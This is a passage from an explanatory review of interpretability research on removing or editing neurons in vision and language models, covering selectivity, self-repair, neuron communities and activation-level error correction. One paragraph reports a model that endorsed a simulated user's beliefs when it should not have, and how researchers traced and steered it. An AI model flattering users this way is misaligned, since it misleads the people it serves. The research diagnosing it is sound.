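| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

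So 20 units were close to both necessary and sufficient for telling ski resorts from other scenes, though a network with only these units could hardly classify scenes in general. The same held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average score of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered the score by only 3.6 points on average.

The two columns use different scales, which makes them harder to compare. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its score of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, because the score averages that figure with the roughly 100% of other scenes it correctly rejects. By the same calculation, it recognizes about 28% of ski resorts after losing four units and 7% after losing 20. The 56-point loss from removing 20 units lowers accuracy over all classes by only 0.15 points.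 The measured drop was 0.7 points, so most of it must have come from other classes.

The 20 units are therefore not specific to ski resorts, and calling them "ski resort units" would be a mistake, like naming transistors after *Donkey Kong*. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes, while units important to only one class or none were harder to interpret.

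This complicates the original disagreement, because a unit can be interpretable without being selective for one class. A snow detector, for example, is easy to understand but helps the network recognize many kinds of scene. Testing whether class-selective units are important is therefore an imperfect way to test whether interpretable units are.

Bau and colleagues also found evidence without removing any units. They changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but the network then labelled it a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 such images, the units whose activity changed most were those that mattered most to the true class or the false one.

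### Duplicates and differences between classes

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews earlier studies that disagree about whether selectivity is beneficial. The studies may disagree because removing a single unit can have little effect when another unit duplicates it. Amjad and colleagues, for example, confirmed the DeepMind result when they removed single units, but selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

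Removing units also affects some classes more than others. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed half of the units in the first layer of a network for Japanese characters. One class lost 30.9 points and another lost 0.4. For a similar network trained on digits, they suggested that a class might be less affected because its representation is simpler or because the network stores it more redundantly, but removing units at random cannot show which explanation is correct.

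### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a selective unit shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The selectivity term did not cover the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes.

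For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from ordinary training |

Accuracy fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a network for CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity, which corresponds to a positive α, did much more harm. Even the smallest positive α tested significantly lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%.

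A network could in principle lower the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of many units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the highest selectivity they could find also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved. In those last two layers it hardly changed. They are close to the output, and their units were the ones that Zhou's and Bau's groups found to be specialized.

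Meta AI (2020), where both researchers worked, asked in a summary for a general audience whether class selectivity is "part of the engine or part of the exhaust". It argued that researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons if a network can recognize cats just as well without them.

The training experiments show that selective units are only one way to solve the task, so an account of how one network recognizes cats may be wrong for another network that is just as accurate. They do not show that an ordinary network makes no use of its cat neurons, because a network trained to avoid such neurons is a different network. The bed and ski resort experiments show that ordinary networks do rely on some selective units.

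Meta AI reports that the less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a more direct test. If networks need units that are selective for curves, removing such a unit should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. The experimenter would also remove directions that represent curves across many units. If this did more damage, it would mean that the network relies more on the distributed representation. The test uses features instead of classes and measures damage only where the feature is present, so it would avoid both main problems with the first DeepMind experiments. They cite earlier work by Bau and colleagues on image generators as a good example of testing a causal prediction.

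### Removing trees and adding doors

In the ski resort experiment, the researchers chose units for their effect and then looked at what the units detected. Bau and colleagues reversed this order with a generator that draws outdoor scenes with churches. They ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with the trees in the finished pictures, then set the top 20 units to zero.

Removing the units that matched trees erased 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, and the network filled the gaps with walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. Because the researchers had picked the units only by their match with trees, this is good evidence that the label describes what the units do. It does not show that these units alone produce trees, since almost half of the tree pixels remained.

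They also forced 20 units that matched doors to a high activation at one chosen place in the picture. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited that building. Doors appeared most easily where there had been a window. Doing this in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door.

So the effect of the door units depends on the activity of other units at the same location. "Draws doors" is a fair label, but it leaves out the computation that determines whether a door appears there. Someone who tested the units only in the sky would have concluded that they do nothing.

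### Vision transformers

Most of this work used convolutional networks. Recent studies of vision transformers often remove attention heads or learned features instead of neurons, so they provide only indirect evidence about the original disagreement, but they support the point about single classes.

*ReMem* (2025) set MLP neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's final representation of each image changed. Based on the ten most influential neurons in the top MLP block, the paper suggests that neurons there act as experts, alone or in small groups, and divide the work largely by class. This agrees with what Zhou's group found near the output of AlexNet, although ten neurons picked for their influence are little evidence about the rest. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) also reports that a model's most influential neuron paths cluster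 by image class.

Removing part of a network can raise accuracy on some classes and lower it on others while the average barely changes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) removed attention heads that seemed to carry gender bias. Average accuracy over 19 affected occupations and other classes stayed about the same, but accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and fell by 5.4 for nurses. Those heads had made the model more likely to label pictures of female doctors "nurse".

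*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found a similar effect with autoencoder features. Removing selected features at one layer raised overall accuracy from 68.8% to 70.1% and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 22.4% to 36.6%. Removing random features at that layer changed neither figure by more than 0.2 points. The gains at the other eleven layers tested were smaller or absent.

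Comparison with random removal shows that the damage comes from the particular parts removed, not from their number. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the circuits found for images lowered transformers' accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by 0.81. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removed the ten learned concepts with the strongest connections to a class in CLIP, and mean accuracy over 50 classes fell from 60% to 22%. Both results show that small, well-chosen sets of nodes or concepts can be important, but they don't show that single neurons are.

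Large vision models also seem to have many redundant neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) silenced neurons in InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The model failed to perceive an object only after 8% to 26% of the neurons in its image-processing part were silenced. For dogs, this took 20,000 of 239,616 neurons. In the small module that passes visual information to the language model, silencing 70 of 9,216 was enough, possibly because all the visual information has to go through that module, which leaves less room for duplicates.

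The choice of measure still matters in newer designs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studied a hybrid of a transformer and another architecture, in which some blocks adjust their own parameters to each image. Freezing those parameters in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Freezing them in every such block did between a fifth and a third as much damage as disabling the blocks altogether. In two of the blocks, 16 of 18 ways of freezing the parameters lowered accuracy but raised the probability the model gave the right class, so the adjustment would look helpful or harmful depending on which measure an experimenter used.

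*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no significant relation between how well people could interpret their features and how accurately they classified ImageNet images. All three correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, so the more interpretable models tended to be less accurate, which is consistent with the experiments on rewarding selectivity. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily have missed a real relation.

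## Removing neurons from language models

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a language model's equivalent of the cat neuron, a single unit whose value distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Nobody had trained the network to do this. It was an LSTM, a recurrent design common before transformers, which reads a text piece by piece and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at each step. The network had 4,096 units and was trained for about a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews.

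The researchers then ran film reviews through the network and gave the units' final values to a simple classifier. With all 4,096 units, the classifier was right on 92.88% of the reviews. When they instead used a threshold on just one unit, they got 92.30% right. They concluded that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. The model wrote mostly positive reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and mostly negative reviews when they fixed it at −1.

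In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether the classifier needed the sentiment neuron by training it on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the accuracy of each version on four sets of reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
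|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford set accuracy rose slightly, so other units clearly carried the information too. On the same set, 100 randomly chosen units usually gave higher accuracy than the sentiment neuron alone. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted units with the highest classifier weights first, accuracy fell to the sentiment neuron's level only when about 100 of the 4,096 units were left.

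Donnelly and Roegiest left the neuron out of the classifier's input and trained a new classifier, which could learn to use the other units instead. They never silenced the neuron in the running language model, which has no such chance to relearn and might still depend on the neuron when it predicts the next character. I therefore think Leavitt and Morcos overstate the result when they cite this study as finding that removing the neuron barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. The experiment that fixed the neuron at extreme values shows that it can influence the text, but not that the model needs it.

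*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* later found that, in a range of models, one direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment and affects the output. If the LSTM also had such a direction, the two early results are consistent, because a neuron close to that direction would predict sentiment well, and so would many other neurons that each contribute a little to it.

### Two units for singular and plural

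In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed units from an LSTM that had learned to predict words in Wikipedia. The LSTM had two layers of 650 units. While the model was running, they set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form, such as "greets" after "the boy near the cars". They used 600 sentences of each type, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

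Two units stood out in how much their removal hurt performance. Removing unit 988 did serious damage only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 only when it was plural. A dash in the table marks a loss of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets… | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets… | 99.2% | – | – |
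| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet… | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |
| Mixed sentences from real text | 93.9% | – | 75.3% |

The damage was greatest when another noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. In simple sentences, removing any single unit had little effect. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that store the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when that noun is the subject. Removing those ten together lowered accuracy on simple sentences more than removing random groups of ten did.

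In the last row, the singular unit looks unimportant on ordinary text because few sentences depend on it. The same effect appears in image classifiers.

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units hold on to the subject's number. An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word by the rule

new C = f × old C + i × candidate

The candidate is a value computed from the current word and the network's previous state. The gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the candidate to add, respectively. In an invented example, a unit has stored −1 for "boy" and the word "cars" produces a candidate of 0.8. With f = 1 and i = 0, the memory stays at −1. With f = 0.2 and i = 0.9, it becomes −0.2 + 0.72 = 0.52, which no longer represents the subject.

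A third unit, number 1150, seems to set these gates. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb, then drops abruptly. Its weights to both number units are extreme outliers, and push f towards 1 and i towards 0 while it is active. The experimenters found it by looking for units whose activity tracks sentence structure. It had not stood out when they removed units one at a time, but removing the whole group of such units lowered accuracy on most of the sentence types with an intervening noun.

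The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the mechanism fails when one long-distance agreement sits inside another. The two number units are then storing the number of the outer subject, so the inner verb depends on units that track the nearest noun, which often produces the wrong verb form.

### Self-repair

The LSTM had no substitute for its number units on those difficult sentences. Transformers often have substitutes, and their later layers can also change what they do after a removal, which researchers call self-repair.

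McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, noticed it when two measures of a component's importance disagreed. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word if everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter removes the component and lets the later layers run. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because a removal could also damage later layers that rely on the missing output.

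They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effects of all the later layers again. Removing an attention layer led to two kinds of change:

- A later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. When they removed layer 18, for example, layer 20 partly took over.
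- Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, lowered it less.

Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit, a later MLP layer subtracts 1, and a backup layer adds nothing, for a total of 1. After the attention layer is removed, the MLP layer subtracts nothing and the backup layer adds 0.4, for a total of 0.4. The logit has fallen by only 0.6, although the attention layer had a direct effect of 2. The later layers have made up for the other 1.4, or 70%, which is about what McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers of the real model.

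The backup hides a contribution that the intact model used. But the MLP layer was already cancelling half of the first layer's output before the removal, so a direct effect of 2 overstates what the first layer achieved in the intact model. In this example, the removed layer's importance therefore lies between the two measures.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

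self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. For some heads, changes later in the model more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

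Some of this repair needs no backup component at all. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides the token's list of numbers by a factor that reflects the list's overall size. Removing a head often makes the list smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, and no other component responds, then

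change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this change in scale accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The change also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head, on the words where it contributed most, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases when they substituted the head's output on another text, and in every case when they substituted zero.

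In the other mechanism they identified, small sets of MLP neurons partly erase what earlier components have written, and erase less when those components write less. The sets differ from prompt to prompt. McGrath and colleagues point out that such neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own intermediate results. A program that names neurons from the passages that activate them most would still name these.

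Nobody knows why models repair themselves. The model in *The Hydra Effect* did so despite being trained without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as the cause because it teaches networks to cope with missing parts. In that paper, McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can work without them.

A small effect from a single removal is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. These experiments removed heads and layers, so the 70% figure may not apply to neurons, but the problem is general. McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are also more likely to have others that compensate for their removal. Measuring direct effects alongside the removal helps to reveal this compensation, as does removing several candidates together.

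### One neuron per Sudoku cell

No later layer can compensate for the loss of a neuron in the last MLP layer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, the study of the Sudoku-solving transformer, removed neurons from that layer, which may be one reason why the effect was so clean.

The model has eight layers and learned from 2.7 million puzzles. It writes its solution one placement at a time, choosing from 729 possible placements (nine digits in each of 81 cells). The researchers looked in the last layer for neurons that activate when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. They found 91, with one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

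Such a neuron determines which cell the model fills next, rather than which digit goes there. In 98.8% of cases, the correct digit already had the highest logit within its cell before the last MLP layer. The neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, without changing those in other cells. Suppose the right digit in cell A has a logit of 6, the wrong ones have 1, and the best placement in cell B has 8. If A's neuron adds 11 to the logit of every digit in A, the right digit rises to 17 and the wrong ones to 12, so the model fills cell A with the right digit instead of filling cell B.

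This explains why, in the earlier test on boards with two such cells, averaging out one cell's neurons stopped the model from predicting that placement, whose probability fell by 0.59, but not the other. The other cell's logit rose slightly, by about as much as a slight change in the normalization factor could produce, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

The network is small and only does Sudoku, and the researcher knows in advance from the puzzle's rules which conditions to look for. In a general language model, it is much less obvious which behaviours might have their own neurons.

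### Searching for groups in ten million prompts

Most of the studies so far began with a task that people had chosen, such as agreement or addition. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together, and only then asked what the groups do. They used Llama 3.1 8B and ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The search has three steps:

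1. For each prompt, take the word that the model considers most likely to come next. Score every MLP neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of that word's log probability, ignoring the sign. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Build a graph with neurons as its points. Connect two neurons if they appear together on these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
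3. Run a community detection algorithm called Leiden, which divides the graph into densely connected groups. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pool the groups of up to 128 neurons.

The second step has to account for common neurons, which often appear together by chance. If two neurons each appear on 1% of the lists, they should coincide by chance on about 1,000 of ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they coincide 1,300 times, the excess is more than nine standard deviations. The researchers kept connections with an excess of at least eight standard deviations.

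Seventeen neurons were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. The researchers called these "always on", took them out of the groups, and left them active during the tests, presumably because removing them would make almost any prediction worse.

They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. To measure the damage, they used the KL divergence between the model's original probabilities p and its new probabilities q:

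KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q)

It is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one word and the removal halves that word's probability, the KL divergence is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the probability falls from 1 to 0.82, it is 0.2. A group, or community, had to pass three tests on the same prompt and within the same set of layers:

- Community necessity. Removing the group changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
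- Sufficiency. Keeping the group and the always-on neurons, while removing every other MLP neuron in those layers, preserves the prediction, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity. Removing the group as well, so that only the always-on neurons remain in those layers, changes the prediction by at least 0.7.

Without the third test, any group would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction did not need.

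The method found thousands of groups that pass. Nine neurons determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there". Two neurons in one layer lower the probability of the word "fraction". Eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 help with addition, close to where Feucht and colleagues found their 28 number neurons. To check the first step, the researchers compared the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 with those already known. They recovered 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

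### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The group of six neurons that Shilov and colleagues examined most closely makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The neurons are in six different layers between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, the most likely next word is "crucial".

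The group might pass the tests on some prompts without handling "an" in general, so the researchers took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them.

| What they removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| Everything except the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

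Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers account for nearly all of these layers' contribution to the prediction. Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing on most prompts. Removing the group also made little difference where other words already determined the continuation, as in "to give you an example".

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. Zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron, so part of the 4.99 may come from giving the later layers unusual input. This matters less for the 0.053, because tens of thousands of unusual zeros would make the prediction harder to preserve.

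The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They turned off the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones. The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
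| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect, although the six together are essential. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together adds about 0.6 to the KL divergence, while removing either alone adds at most about 0.01. By the interaction formula, they therefore behave like two inputs when either one is enough.

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Its result resembles that of self-repair, but it may work differently. Several neurons could push the prediction the same way from the start, more strongly than needed, or some could push harder when another is removed. Removing combinations of neurons doesn't show which happens, because the researchers report how the predictions changed but not how the remaining neurons' activations did.

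### When a single neuron is critical

Other groups have almost no spare capacity. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies a name from earlier in the text. Given a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe", the model completes a later mention with "Delta", but without the group it writes "location". Under the same conditions as for "an", removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the group's mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, more harm than removing all six "an" neurons did.

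Very small sets of neurons can thus be critical, as they were in the LSTM and in the module that connects InstructBLIP's image and language parts. In both cases, the information seems to have to pass through the set. Removing such a set still falls far short of disabling the whole model. The copying result comes from 100 prompts on which the group had already passed the tests, with most of the MLP neurons in its layers switched off. The damage to other behaviours is unknown.

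A model can have both self-repair and critical neurons because it can have several routes to one prediction and only one route to another. The number of routes can also change with the sentence, as it did for the LSTM's verbs. An average over many prompts would mix these cases together.

### What the groups leave unexplained

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This share falls to 8.7% if a single group has to account for at least four of the model's 32 layers, and to 3.3% if it has to account for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons are enough for 6.7% of prompts.

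Some of this coverage is due to chance, because the researchers tried many groups and many sets of layers on each prompt. To estimate how much, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes, and ran the same tests in a smaller experiment. The real groups covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% for the shuffled ones. Groups built from the most active neurons, without using gradients, did no better than the shuffled ones, covering 2.5% to 2.7%, which suggests that a neuron's activation alone is a poor guide to whether the prediction depends on it.

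For about nine prompts in ten, the search found no group that accounts for even one layer's contribution. Those predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons. The search may also have missed small groups, because it assigned each neuron to only one group at each setting and the data contains few examples of rare behaviours. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on how much of the model small groups could explain.

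Coverage is also uneven across kinds of behaviour. Shilov and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, classify more than 5,000 of the groups, all from one of the six settings, which by itself covers 5.7% of prompts. They warn that the model's labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
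| Holding down or favouring particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

Recalling facts and calculating make up less than 3% of what these groups cover, or under 0.2% of all prompts. These are the tasks that most interest people who worry about a model's mistakes.

The method only partly explains even a covered prompt, because the tests change neurons only at the last token and leave attention and every layer outside the chosen set intact. In "2 + 5 =", some neurons may detect the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and others may add them at the last token. The method can find only the neurons that add, and it cannot show how the numbers reach the last token.

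## Correcting an output by changing neuron activations

Removing a neuron usually makes a model worse. But if the neuron pushes the model towards a wrong answer, removing it can correct the answer. Meyes and colleagues saw this by accident when they deleted two units and their network read more fives correctly. Someone who wants to do it on purpose starts from a particular mistake:

1. Take one wrong output and choose a score for the mistake, such as the logit of the wrong answer minus the logit of the right one.
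2. Estimate how much each neuron contributed to that score, usually by attribution.
3. Read the descriptions of the highest-ranked neurons and look for any that seem irrelevant to the task.
4. Multiply the activations of those neurons by a constant while the model runs. Zero switches a neuron off, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles its activation.
5. Check the original mistake again, then similar inputs, then unrelated ones.

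The weights stay the same, so the correction lasts only while someone keeps applying it.

The procedure needs a description of every neuron that might appear in the ranking. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that they match a human expert's on automated measures of quality. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions per neuron, and the researchers kept the one that best helped a simulator predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons could score well on a similar test and still be wrong about half of what activated the neuron.

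### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can incorrectly answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In 2024, the research lab Transluce examined this mistake with an interface that shows which neurons are linked to an answer and lets the user change their activations. Transluce's descriptions of the linked neurons included topics such as Bible verses and dates. When neurons of this kind were switched off, the model answered correctly.

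The explanation is appealing because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September (9/11) comes after 8 September (9/8). In both cases the part after the separator is a whole number, and 11 is more than 8. In a decimal, 9.8 means 9.80, which is larger than 9.11.

A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders* describes a similar repair. The model had said that "berry" contains no "rs". The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees, and suppressed them. The model then correctly answered 2. The comment reports only one question and no controls. The edited model might answer 2 for any word, and it might do worse on questions about prices in India.

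A single decimal comparison is just as weak a test. There are 801 pairs in which one number has one digit after the point (9.1 to 9.9) and the other has two (9.10 to 9.99), leaving out ties such as 9.8 and 9.80. A model that reads the numbers as verses always picks the number with two decimal digits as larger, and is right on 441 pairs, or 55%. A model that always picks the shorter number is right on 9.8 and 9.11 but on only 360 pairs overall, or 45%. An edit that replaced the first rule with the second would therefore correct the answer for 9.8 and 9.11 but lower overall accuracy. To detect this, the test has to include pairs like 9.8 and 9.91, where the verse reading gives the right answer. It should also include questions about real verses and dates, which the edited model still has to put in order.

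*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the error to tokenization instead. In its account, "9.11" often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", while "9.9" ends in the token "9", and the model compares the last tokens. The two explanations are compatible, since a separate token for "11" may make the verse reading easy.

However, tokenization is unlikely to be the whole cause. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports tests of the same model with the question in two formats. The model was wrong every time with the official chat template and right every time with a simple format that puts "Q:" before the question. The wording of the question was identical, so the tokens for the numbers were presumably the same.

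Comparing the two formats could also test the Bible-verse explanation. If the Bible-verse neurons cause the error, they should be less active, or have less influence, in the simple format. Raising their activations in the simple format to the levels seen in the chat format should bring the error back.

OpenAI used such a two-way check on a different fault, with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. One model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and ranked features by how much their attribution differed between the two replies. Many of the top 100 features could be used to steer the faulty model towards appropriate replies or a separate, well-behaved model towards bad ones. Pairing the replies helps because anything that contributes equally to both cancels out.

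### Units that spoil generated pictures

The best-measured repair of this kind is in *GAN Dissection*, where Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to remove visible flaws, or artifacts, from the scenes an image generator produced. For each of the 512 units in one layer, they looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated it most. In about ten minutes, they found 20 units whose pictures had noticeable artifacts. They then set those units to zero.

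They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's representations of real and generated images. A lower FID is better. They also asked people whether an edited picture looked more realistic than the original.

| Units set to zero | FID | Judgements favouring the edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
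| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units shows that the improvement depended on which 20 units were removed. Bau and colleagues also report that the parts of the pictures without artifacts stayed the same. But they calculated the FID on 10,000 pictures chosen for strongly activating the artifact units. The 16-point improvement therefore applies to the pictures most in need of repair, and the average picture probably improved less.

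A program can do part of the search by generating 200,000 pictures and scoring each unit by the FID of the 10,000 pictures that activate it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among the 20 that people had picked. Removing the 20 units that the program found also repaired pictures.

Artifacts are a favourable case because they don't belong in any good picture. In the same generators, some objects that do belong were harder to remove. Switching off 20 units per kind of object removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the room. If they are right, a mistake in how the generator draws chairs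 would be much harder to remove by switching off units than a stray artifact.

### Text neurons in a misled classifier

Unlike an artifact in a picture, which people can see, a classifier's shortcut may go unnoticed until the data change. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes an experiment that created such a shortcut on purpose. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 images per class, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of the training images. Each of the 1,000 test images had a random class name written on it, usually a wrong one. The classifier labeled 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% when the images had no misleading text.

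MILAN, the paper's method for describing neurons, used the words "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers measured how much removing each of these units lowered accuracy on validation images held out from the training set. They then removed the units one after another, starting with those whose removal did the least harm.

Removing 13 text units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which closed 44% of the gap. Removing units in the same order but ignoring their descriptions raised accuracy by less than 1 point, so the descriptions were useful.

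The 4.9-point gain is optimistic, because the researchers chose to stop at 13 units by looking at the misleading test images, which someone repairing a real classifier would not have. Using only the validation images to decide, they would have removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points, or 31 images in 1,000.

The order in which the units were removed may have limited the repair. Half of the validation images carry the correct name, as in the training set, so a unit that detects names well improves validation accuracy. Removing it would lower that accuracy, so the procedure leaves it until late. The units that contributed most to the classifier's errors on the test images may therefore have been among those that remained. Using validation images without text would avoid this problem.

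### Predicting errors from neuron descriptions

A neuron's description can also help people find mistakes before they cause trouble. Mu and Andreas tried this with their logical formulas. The neurons they studied feed directly into the output layer, so the weight from a neuron to a class shows how the neuron affects that class's score. They looked for neurons that had a large weight to a class and a formula that included something irrelevant to that class.

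One neuron that supports the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that is not blue. Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

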